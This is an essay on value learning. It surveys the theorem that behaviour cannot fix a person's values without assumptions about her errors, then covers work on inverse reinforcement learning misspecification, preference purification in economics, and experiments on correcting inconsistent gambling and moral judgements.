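Two learners could predict the reluctant judge's verdicts equally well and still give her opposite advice, because one treated her reluctance as a bias and the other as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behavioural data is enough to show which learner is right, and argued that choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help either.

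### Any values fit any behaviour

Their proof describes a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy lists what she would do in every situation she could face. Her reward function represents her values by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner represents how she turns values into behaviour, including all her biases and limits, so it takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π, which means that someone with those values and that way of planning would behave exactly as she does.

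The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

It follows that behaviour places no limit on a person's values until the observer assumes something about her planner, even though everyone thinks that values have some influence on what people do. Further observation can't help, because the policy already covers every experiment she might take part in and every question she might answer. Some other ambiguities in reward inference, such as the scale of the utilities, are milder because they leave the ranking unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

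An assistant that guesses wrong could do a great deal of harm. Its regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one, measured by the person's true reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that behaviour can't rule out. Suppose the best and worst policies are worth 10 and −10 under the reward function for which they are furthest apart. If the assistant's policy is worth 4, its regret is 6. If the person's values are exactly the reverse, the same policy is worth −4 and its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, the largest regret possible, so at least one is 10 or more.

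### Explanations that fit everyone

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy, and call them degenerate. In the reward-blind pair, every action has a reward of 0 and the planner carries out the policy. In the greedy pair, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward. In the reversed pair, she gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

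The table applies them to a woman who would throw the switch but not push the man. The last column gives an explanation that a defender of the rational-plus-error view might offer, that she values only lives, at −0.2 per death, but is biased against pushing.

| Action | Reward-blind | Greedy | Reversed | Values lives, biased against pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch (she does) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
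| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Push the man | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Refrain from pushing (she does) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **What an assistant maximising this reward would do** | Anything | Whatever she does | Leave the switch alone and push the man | Throw the switch and push the man |

All four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. The greedy explanation uses the same method as the function that assigned 1 to every ruling the inconsistent magistrate approved.

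### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that contains a compatible planner and reward function can produce the policy by applying one to the other, which takes a short extra instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
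2. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, these lines would give 1 to the action in the policy and 0 to every other action, then pick the highest.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

A sensible explanation also has a mirror image, which reverses both the planner and the values. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the behaviour is unchanged and the program gains only two minus signs. In the mirror image of the table's last column, the woman wants as many people as possible to die. She mistakenly acts against this aim when she throws the switch, but achieves it on the footbridge because she can't bring herself to push.

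The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. These points show that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the degenerate ones, because the policy is complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might be one that applies a sensible planner to her real values. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program.

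Even so, an observer would be relying on a difference of a few lines of code, whose size depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes the length of the shortest programs by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, have short programs. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and choosing a language because it favours the right values would mean assuming in advance which values are right.

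Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem, because the reward-blind pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex doesn't remove it either, because an observer could satisfy that rule by using the reward-blind pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

### Looking inside the head

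The theorem is about behaviour, so evidence about how a brain produces that behaviour might better separate values from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls rather than folding. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. Alice would call in either case, though her goals in this hand would be opposite.

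If Alice were a computer program with accurately labelled parts, her code might show whether she was trying to win or lose. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. The parts of a brain have no labels, so we could not read Alice's aims from her brain in the same way.

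In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a device whose mechanism is fully known. It keeps pressing one button until somebody outside presses a switch, and then it presses another. The switch might override the device's wish to press the first button, free it to press the second as it always wanted, or change what it wants. One reader objected that asking what the device wants makes no sense, since clicking a retractable pen changes what the pen does and nobody asks what the pen wants. Armstrong replied that many human values are like the device, because considerations that may or may not be relevant sway them.

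The reader is probably right about the device. If having a goal means choosing between actions by predicting their results, as a chess program does, then the device has no goals and a person usually has them. A good enough account of the brain could therefore rule out the reward-blind pair. It would be less useful in the footbridge case. If a scan confirmed Cushman's theory and found a stored aversion to shoving, researchers would know how the woman reached her verdict, but they would still have to decide whether the aversion is one of her values or an error in how she pursues them.

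### Assumptions that people share

People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can work out what someone is trying to do even when the attempt fails. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a value and what as an error, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone.

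A machine could learn from observation which acts people call mistakes. The assumption that people are right to call them that would be normative, though fairly modest, and in many cases hardly anyone would dispute it.

Armstrong suggests more specific assumptions in *Normative assumptions*. One is that people's regrets are accurate, so someone who says she knew a decision was wrong when she made it has probably acted against her values. Another is that certain things shouldn't affect a choice. If people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, almost everyone calls this a bias. If they offer more because the seller complimented them instead of insulting them, it looks less like one. If the exchange is broadcast to the world, paying more to a polite seller seems rational. In each case something other than the product changes the offer, and whether people call this an error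 depends on which emotions and social concerns they think matter.

Armstrong therefore proposes teaching a system to recognise the emotions that people care about and the stories they tell about themselves, so that it can use these to interpret what they say about their values. Asking people would not be enough, because they sometimes lie or deceive themselves, and the people who label the lies may do the same. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises a later proposal of his, which starts from simple preferences that people hold in particular contexts. It sorts these by level, with preferences about preferences first, and combines them into a utility function. Armstrong accepts that people's values are inconsistent and incomplete, and that different cultures would fill the gaps differently.

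Shared judgements help identify errors in cases like anchoring on random numbers or a smoker who wants to quit. They help much less with the footbridge case, where about half of the participants in the 42-country survey endorsed pushing. Regret doesn't settle whether refusing to push was an error, because someone who refused might be haunted by the five deaths and still believe she did the right thing. She could also reflect on her refusal, but an observer would need a further assumption about which kinds of reflection to trust.

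### A better prediction can be worse advice

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without using a theorem about complexity. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of experiences. The observer has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem, and thinks it is still far from solved.

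Christiano's reason is that accuracy, the usual standard for judging a model, is the wrong one here. A system with a perfectly accurate model of a person could still only imitate her, like the one that would hand the smoker a cigarette. How it should depart from her behaviour depends on the error model. Simple error models have worked for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city. He also thinks that looking for what the brain is optimising would probably lead to something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values.

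Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small mazes, some of them impatient, overconfident or erratic. They used a neural network as the planner and inferred rewards that would explain the agents' moves. They then measured how much of the maximum true reward a system would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

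| What the learner assumed about the agents | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| They plan almost perfectly, with the details learned from data | 86.4% |
| Their rewards are known in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes | 89.5% |
| Nothing about how well they plan | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row could choose any planner, and it made the best predictions. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from nearly perfect planning. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved possible therefore occurred in this experiment, and the better predictions did not reveal it.

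The experiment also shows that a weak normative assumption can help a great deal. A system learning moral values could copy the most successful learner by starting from cases where everyone agrees on what matters. But that learner also had to assume that agents plan the same way in every maze. People may agree that a rescue boat should go to five people rather than one, but nobody shoves anyone in that case, so it can't show whether an aversion to shoving is an error.

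### When the error model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume an error model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how wrong the standard models can be without misleading the learner. A learner that assumes perfect rationality is reliable only if the person is perfectly rational. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still find the best policy as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, which the smoker does not. If it also needs to rank the other policies, its error model can safely be wrong only about the value of β.

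None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct values. Any error in the factor, however small, can put the inferred values as far as 0.5 from the true ones, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 means that their rankings are exact opposites. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the problem affects most models of behaviour.

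Suppose someone gains 900 in value from entering a clinic and loses 1,000 from leaving it the next day. If she values tomorrow at 0.9 times today, the gain and loss cancel out and don't affect what she does. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether they are among her values. If the true factor is 0.91, they add up to −10. With amounts a million times larger, they would add up to −10 million, and an assistant that included them would keep her out of the clinic almost regardless of the consequences.

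Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter just as much. With β at 1, someone who values one option 0.01 units more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if she values it 0.01 units less. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also proved that a tiny error in the model can lead to a very large one in the inferred values, but their proof uses a person whose biases affect precisely the actions that the learner happens to observe. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they showed that

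expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model,

where c measures how sharply the person's choices depend on her values. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound. They found the same pattern in simulated mazes and in a game about landing a spacecraft, where they used recordings of ten people who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the learner's model came closer to how these people really played, its estimate of their goal improved steadily.

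These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups measure error differently. In the example with 0.01 units, Hong and colleagues would count a tiny error, since the numbers hardly change, while Skalse and Abate would count the largest possible error, since the ranking reverses. Hong's measure seems more sensible if the person is almost indifferent. But someone who cares deeply and judges erratically could produce the same frequencies, and for her the reversal would be serious.

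The optimistic result also depends on conditions that moral judgement may not meet. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of values fits the data best, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. In their experiments the learner had to estimate a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Strong log-concavity also requires every change in a person's values to affect her choices. Someone who refuses to kill except to prevent a catastrophe doesn't meet this condition, because caring somewhat more about the lives at stake would not change her answers in ordinary cases.

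Some errors in the model are much worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the learner takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and infers the opposite of her values. For example, a bystander who never noticed the switch might appear to want the five workmen dead. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares several kinds of bias in simulations and finds that the biases impair inference much less than wrongly assuming the person is Boltzmann-rational.

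*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether researchers can reduce the mismatch between people's answers and the learner's model by influencing how people express their preferences. This makes sense when the aim is to help people report something they already want, such as which of two routes a robot should take. It is riskier for moral judgement. If someone refused to put a price on a life, and researchers trained her to answer as the model expects, her answers would be easier to fit but would no longer show her refusal.

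## Telling a mistake from a commitment

A person can often say which of her judgements were mistakes. She might withdraw one as soon as she sees that it conflicts with another, but stand by a different one however often someone asks. What she says is still behaviour, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem an observer who trusts it is making a normative assumption. But under this assumption, she decides which judgements are errors. In full-information theories, an imaginary, better-informed version of her decides, whereas an experimenter can show a real person her own answers and ask again.

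### Preferences without the mistakes

Economists have found the same problem in ordinary buying and selling. In one experiment, students who could take either a coffee mug or some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. Both groups were choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

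*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how economists usually respond to inconsistent decisions. In what the paper calls preference purification, they treat these decisions as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without the mistakes. They then use these preferences to judge what would make the person better off.

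The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious method of this kind. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as how a cafeteria arranges its food. If a customer picks fruit over cake under every arrangement, she prefers fruit. If her pick depends on the arrangement, the economist can discard any choices she made while her attention or reasoning was impaired. If the remaining choices still conflict, fruit and cake stay unranked.

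The method doesn't attribute any made-up preferences to people, but somebody has to decide which conditions are irrelevant. It is easy to decide that the position of a cake is irrelevant. But deciding whether the difference between pushing a man and throwing a switch is irrelevant leads to the same moral dispute as Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification by treating preferences as judgements. On his account, a person prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks bears on their value. Judgements can result from bad reasoning, so preferences can be mistaken. Hausman lists inattention, overconfidence and addiction among the possible causes, and advises economists to reduce the influence of such flaws before using preferences to measure welfare.

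### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They don't think economists believe this literally, but the method works only if everyone would have a consistent ranking of options once the errors were gone, and they know of no psychological evidence for that. To explain why a customer buys whichever cake is at the front of the counter, a psychologist needs to know how attention affects the weight the customer gives to taste and health, but doesn't need to call any pattern of attention correct.

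Their main argument is about a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information anyone has published. He knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose his reasoning doesn't settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. He could adopt a fixed ranking to be consistent, but he would be making it up, and it makes little sense to say that Joe had it all along.

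The argument shows that better reasoning need not produce a settled ranking, though some people may have one. A SuperReasoner on the footbridge would know every fact about the trolley but might still find that her reasons didn't settle whether saving four extra lives outweighs the wrong of pushing. In that case, there would be no underlying ranking to recover using the rational-plus-error view. If her reasons did settle the question, we would still have to find out in which direction.

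Hausman replied that we can tell what some people want without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally worries about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets. Infante and colleagues answered in 'On the Econ within' (2016) that Joe feels this regret when he is looking at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry. If he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted missing it just as sincerely. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

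This is a problem for Armstrong's suggestion that a learner should assume people's regrets are accurate. It is less of a problem in the case of the smoker who wants to quit, provided he wants to quit even while lighting a cigarette. Regret is better evidence of a mistake when the person feels it both during the act and at other times.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification differently. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can say that Joe's preferences don't fit together without claiming that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside him. This answers the complaint about psychology. But there are usually several ways to make clashing attitudes fit together. The students could make their valuations of the mug consistent at $3.12,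 $7.12 or any other price.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one, she has made a mistake, because price alone determines which offer is better, whatever she thinks of them. They also accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor might have to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risk contradict one another. The doctor could adjust the answers until they fit expected utility theory and act on the result, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

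### Letting people correct their gambles

The statistician Leonard Savage once publicly corrected himself. He had preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He had also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility, which Savage defended.

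Savage saw the conflict between his preferences by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so only the first eleven matter. On those, both pairs offer the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. Savage decided that he would take the certain money, so he reversed his second preference and concluded that he had "corrected an error". Yet he still felt drawn to his original answers, and he could also have restored consistency by reversing his first preference instead.

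Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first decided whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. The rules included six standard axioms and the opposite of each. One of the opposites was that if A beats B and B beats C, then C beats A. Participants then chose between gambles designed to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and any of these decisions could affect their pay.

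About 85% of participants wanted each axiom, and about 10% wanted its opposite. But people who wanted an axiom broke it no less often than people who didn't. The table covers participants who picked an axiom and then broke it. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding and a few participants who made other changes.

| Axiom | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
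|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When participants resolved a conflict, they sided with the axiom nearly four times out of five. This gives some support to the rational-plus-error view, because participants chose both the standard and the correction. The conflicts they left unresolved are harder to interpret. Participants may have been tired, may not have understood the conflict, or may have wanted the rule in general but not in this case.

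Some people might also change their gambles to fit any rule they had picked. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to check this. Participants were clearly more likely to change their choices to fit the real axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these on 451 new participants. On average, people who had broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is convincing, but both rates are low. Also, 51% of participants had picked the opposite rule, so picking a rule can't have been a considered endorsement for all of them.

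Bayle and colleagues suspect that people don't recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried to avoid this by breaking each conflict into steps small enough to be self-evident before people reconsidered.

Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because some people have reasons for breaking an axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, worried that the absurd opposite rules had made the real axioms look attractive, so they left those rules out. They also let everyone revise their answers, including people who had never endorsed an axiom. They counted a violation as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the axiom, and as a mistake if she changed her choice of gambles and ended up endorsing the axiom.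 About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional.

The experiment used gambles in which an axiom competes with the fear of regret. One gamble offered a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The other offered the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so it was worse by the usual standard. But both depended on the same random number, and one time in five the better gamble would pay nothing while the other paid €30. Someone who dreads that outcome could deliberately choose the worse gamble. The 70% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often people break axioms on purpose in general. The experiment does show that people who reconsider their choices can confirm a violation as well as correct it, and that the results depend on whether the situation gives them a reason to stand by their original choice.

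### A second look at moral cases

Morality has fewer agreed axioms than gambling, but most people accept that similar cases should be judged alike. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them again. One group saw the cases separately both times. A second group saw each pair together the second time. A third group was first shown their original answers and asked whether those answers were consistent, and then judged each pair together.

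At first, 62% of the paired answers were inconsistent. On the second look, people fully resolved 46% of these inconsistencies, reduced another 17%, left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse. The researchers also gave each person an inconsistency score by adding up the differences within their five pairs. This score fell by an average of 23% in the group that saw the cases separately, 38% in the group that saw them together and 48% in the group with the extra prompt. The advantage of seeing the cases together was clear, but the further benefit of the prompt was not statistically significant.

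People seem to move towards consistency, and more so when they can see the comparison. If their answers only varied randomly around a fixed view, some pairs that started out inconsistent would still become more consistent by chance. But chance can't explain the fall in the overall inconsistency score, because that score also includes pairs that started out consistent and could have become less so.

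Someone who rated two equivalent cases 2 and 5 can become consistent by changing either rating, or by moving both to a value in between. Becoming consistent therefore doesn't show which rating was the mistake. Someone who keeps both ratings might see a difference between the cases that the researchers missed. That can't explain everyone who keeps them, because some participants acknowledged an inconsistency and left it unresolved. Others became more consistent without acknowledging that they had been inconsistent.

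The order in which people read the cases can also affect their final verdicts. Someone who reads the footbridge case first might condemn the push and then, to be consistent, condemn the switch, while someone who starts with the switch case might approve of both. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that order influenced professional philosophers' verdicts on such cases about as much as other people's. In 2015 they found that the effects persisted among philosophers with relevant expertise, even when the instructions encouraged them to reflect. Asking people to think harder may therefore strengthen whichever answer they reached first.

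Another person may notice an inconsistency that she has missed. In two experiments with representative British samples of 814 and 1,623 people, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*) found that participants recognised inconsistencies more readily in someone else's judgements than in their own. Participants also spent longer checking the other person's answers, but this explained only a small part of the difference. Making them accountable for their judgements had no effect, which counts against the idea that they were protecting their own views. A person's failure to withdraw a judgement is therefore weak evidence of commitment if nobody else has examined it with her.

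### Answers that change from week to week

People also change their verdicts when nobody has shown them a conflict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66 across the dilemmas. People changed their rating 49% of the time, and 14% of the time they moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. Just over half switched sides on at least one dilemma.

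Philosophers would have no reason to worry if people had changed their minds for good reasons. To find out whether they had, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people a third time, and 241 gave usable answers. Only 19% of the switches between the first two sessions came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. Open-minded people were no more likely than others to change their ratings. People who had switched sides on a dilemma once had about five times the odds of switching again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes mostly didn't last, which suggests that reasons had not produced them.

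That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a person approves of a sacrifice with probability p each time she hears about it, whatever she said before. Over three sessions, the chance that she switches and then switches back is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p),

where the two terms stand for approving, rejecting and approving again, and for the reverse. The chance that she switches and then keeps her new answer is p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p), which is the same. Under pure noise, then, half of the people who switch will switch back, whatever p is and even if it differs between people. Some would land on the midpoint of a real rating scale, so the expected share is a little under half.

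In the study, 12% of answers switched sides between the second and third sessions. Combined with the fivefold odds, this implies that roughly a third of those who had switched once switched back. That is fewer than noise alone would produce, so some of the changes probably lasted, although people may have remembered and repeated their most recent answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also point out that the instability may come from the measurement. People might answer an imaginary dilemma carelessly and be much steadier about a real one.

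Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected data that make it easier to tell these possibilities apart. They asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many children they had, how many years they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

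On average, people departed from their own more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Boltzmann rationality predicts this pattern, but people who had no settled ranking of the difficult pairs would show it too.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often that person's models predicted the same choices for new pairs of patients. If answers varied only because of random noise, models from sessions two weeks apart should match as often as models from sessions a few days apart. Instead, they matched less often as the gap grew, so some people's way of deciding was changing over time.

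People's preferences can change over time for reasons other than reflection. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. One may have concluded that a patient's drinking shouldn't count, while another may have become bored and stopped reading that line. A model of their choices would look the same in either case. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these, and they think the answer depends on why the preference changed.

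### Noise, learning or a new commitment

Suppose a woman chooses in March to give the kidney to a parent rather than a childless patient who would gain more years of life. In April, she faces the same choice and picks the childless patient. The change is noise if she had no reason for it, perhaps because she finds the two patients almost equally deserving. It is learning if she had always cared most about years of life but overlooked that detail in March. It is a new commitment if she used to think that parents deserve priority and no longer does.

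The March answer was a mistake by the standards she held in March only if she changed it because she learned something. If she has a new commitment, she may now call the answer wrong, but a learner that treated it as an error would misdescribe what she valued at the time. The table lists evidence that could help distinguish the three cases.

| Evidence | Noise | Learning | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
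| She judges the same pair twice in one sitting | Her answers may differ | Her answers usually match | Her answers usually match |
| She judges the pair again in May | She may go back to the parent | She keeps the April answer | She keeps the April answer |
| She judges other pairs of patients | No systematic change | She changes answers where she had overlooked years of life | She changes answers wherever one patient is a parent |
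| She stated her principles in March | They don't explain the change | They already supported the April answer | They supported the March answer |

To use the last row, a researcher has to record the person's principles before the answer changes. If the woman explained herself only in April, she might sincerely remember having always held her new view. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants picked their rules before they saw the gambles. A moral version could ask people in advance which features of a patient should never count, and later show them any choices that seemed to depend on those features.

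The researcher could also ask the person in advance which kinds of reconsideration she trusts. She might trust a change of mind that followed a night's sleep, new facts or an argument with a friend, but not one that came from exhaustion or a wish to please the experimenter. Any of these can produce a lasting change, but there is more reason to count a change as a correction if she reached it in a way she had approved beforehand. Her approval might also depend on her mood or the setting, as Joe's view of his true self could, so the researcher would need to ask more than once.

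These tests help show whether the footbridge verdict is a mistake or a commitment. The verdict is comparatively steady. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 10% of people changed their answer between the first two sessions and 7% between the next two, and only a dilemma about a transplant produced fewer changes. Noise is therefore a poor explanation of the verdict for most people. But a habit can be just as steady, so we would also need to know whether a woman who refuses to push keeps refusing after she has read the cases in different orders, and after someone she trusts has challenged her to explain why the switch case is different. If she withdraws the refusal and doesn't return to it, she has probably either corrected a mistake or changed her values, and the principles she stated beforehand would help to show which. If she keeps it, a utilitarian can still argue that she is wrong,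 but can't claim that she is failing to live up to her own standards. If her answer keeps depending on which case she read first, she may not yet have a view about pushing.

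## Learning moral preferences from comparisons

A system that has to learn someone's moral views rarely gets to question her about each answer. Usually it receives only her answers to pairwise comparisons, which are questions that ask which of two options is better. Researchers have used them to model whom a driverless car should spare, how to share food among food banks and which patient should get a kidney. They usually fit the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Each option has a score V, and the probability that the person picks A over B is

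P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B)))).

Suppose a woman gives a kidney patient 0.1 points for each year of life the transplant would add and 0.5 points for each dependent. A patient with one dependent who would gain 10 years scores 1.5, and a patient with no dependents who would gain 20 years scores 2. With β at 1, she picks the first patient 38% of the time. A learner estimates her weights from many such answers.

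Developers commonly train language models on human feedback in the same way. People compare two replies to a prompt, a separate model learns to score the preferred reply higher, and developers train the language model to write replies that score well. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call pairwise comparisons a dominant method in this field.

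The method assumes the rational-plus-error view, since every option has a score and anything the scores don't explain counts as noise. In Flanigan and Si's model, by contrast, a person holds several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible, protecting her family or treating groups proportionately. Each priority is a complete and transitive ranking of decision rules, where a decision rule specifies what to do in every case. The priorities have different weights, but they can conflict in ways the person can't resolve.

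They prove that this model reduces to Bradley-Terry when the person is never undecided and what a priority favours in one case never depends on what happens in other cases.

### What single cases leave out

Suppose a region has two kidneys to give out, and a northern and a southern patient are equally suitable for each one. The north has 60% of the population, and a woman wants its share of the kidneys to be as close to 60% as possible. Following Flanigan and Si, we can score each rule by squaring the gap between each area's actual and ideal share, adding the squares and negating the sum.

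| First kidney | Second kidney | North's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 100% | −0.32 |
| North | South | 50% | −0.02 |
| South | North | 50% | −0.02 |
| South | South | 0% | −0.72 |

A researcher asks her only about the first kidney. Sending it north improves the score by 0.70 if the second is going south, but worsens it by 0.30 if the second is also going north. She doesn't know where the second will go. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, sending the first north improves the score by 0.20 on average, so she prefers north. She prefers north for the second kidney for the same reason. A Bradley-Terry learner fits these answers perfectly and sends both kidneys north, although she would much rather have split them.

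If the two areas had equal populations, the two possibilities would cancel exactly and her answers would not reflect the priority at all. Flanigan and Si describe someone who cares mostly about whoever gets least and slightly about her own family. Suppose the weights are 90% and 10%, and her brother and a stranger have applied for the same two grants. By her own priorities, giving them one grant each is worth 0.95 and giving her brother both is worth 0.10. But only the family priority affects her answers about single grants, so the learner gives her brother both.

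Flanigan and Si prove that no learner can recover such a priority from single cases, however many comparisons it is given. In the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found, the observer lacked a model of how a person turns values into behaviour. This learner could have an exact model and still fail, because it asks only about single cases. Asking the woman whether she would rather split the grants would settle the matter at once.

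The proof assumes that people treat every possible pattern of other decisions alike when they answer. Real people probably have a particular pattern in mind. Someone who believes that hospitals have neglected the south might choose the southern patient every time. Her answers would then contain some information about proportionality, but a learner without data on her belief would infer that she cares more about southerners.

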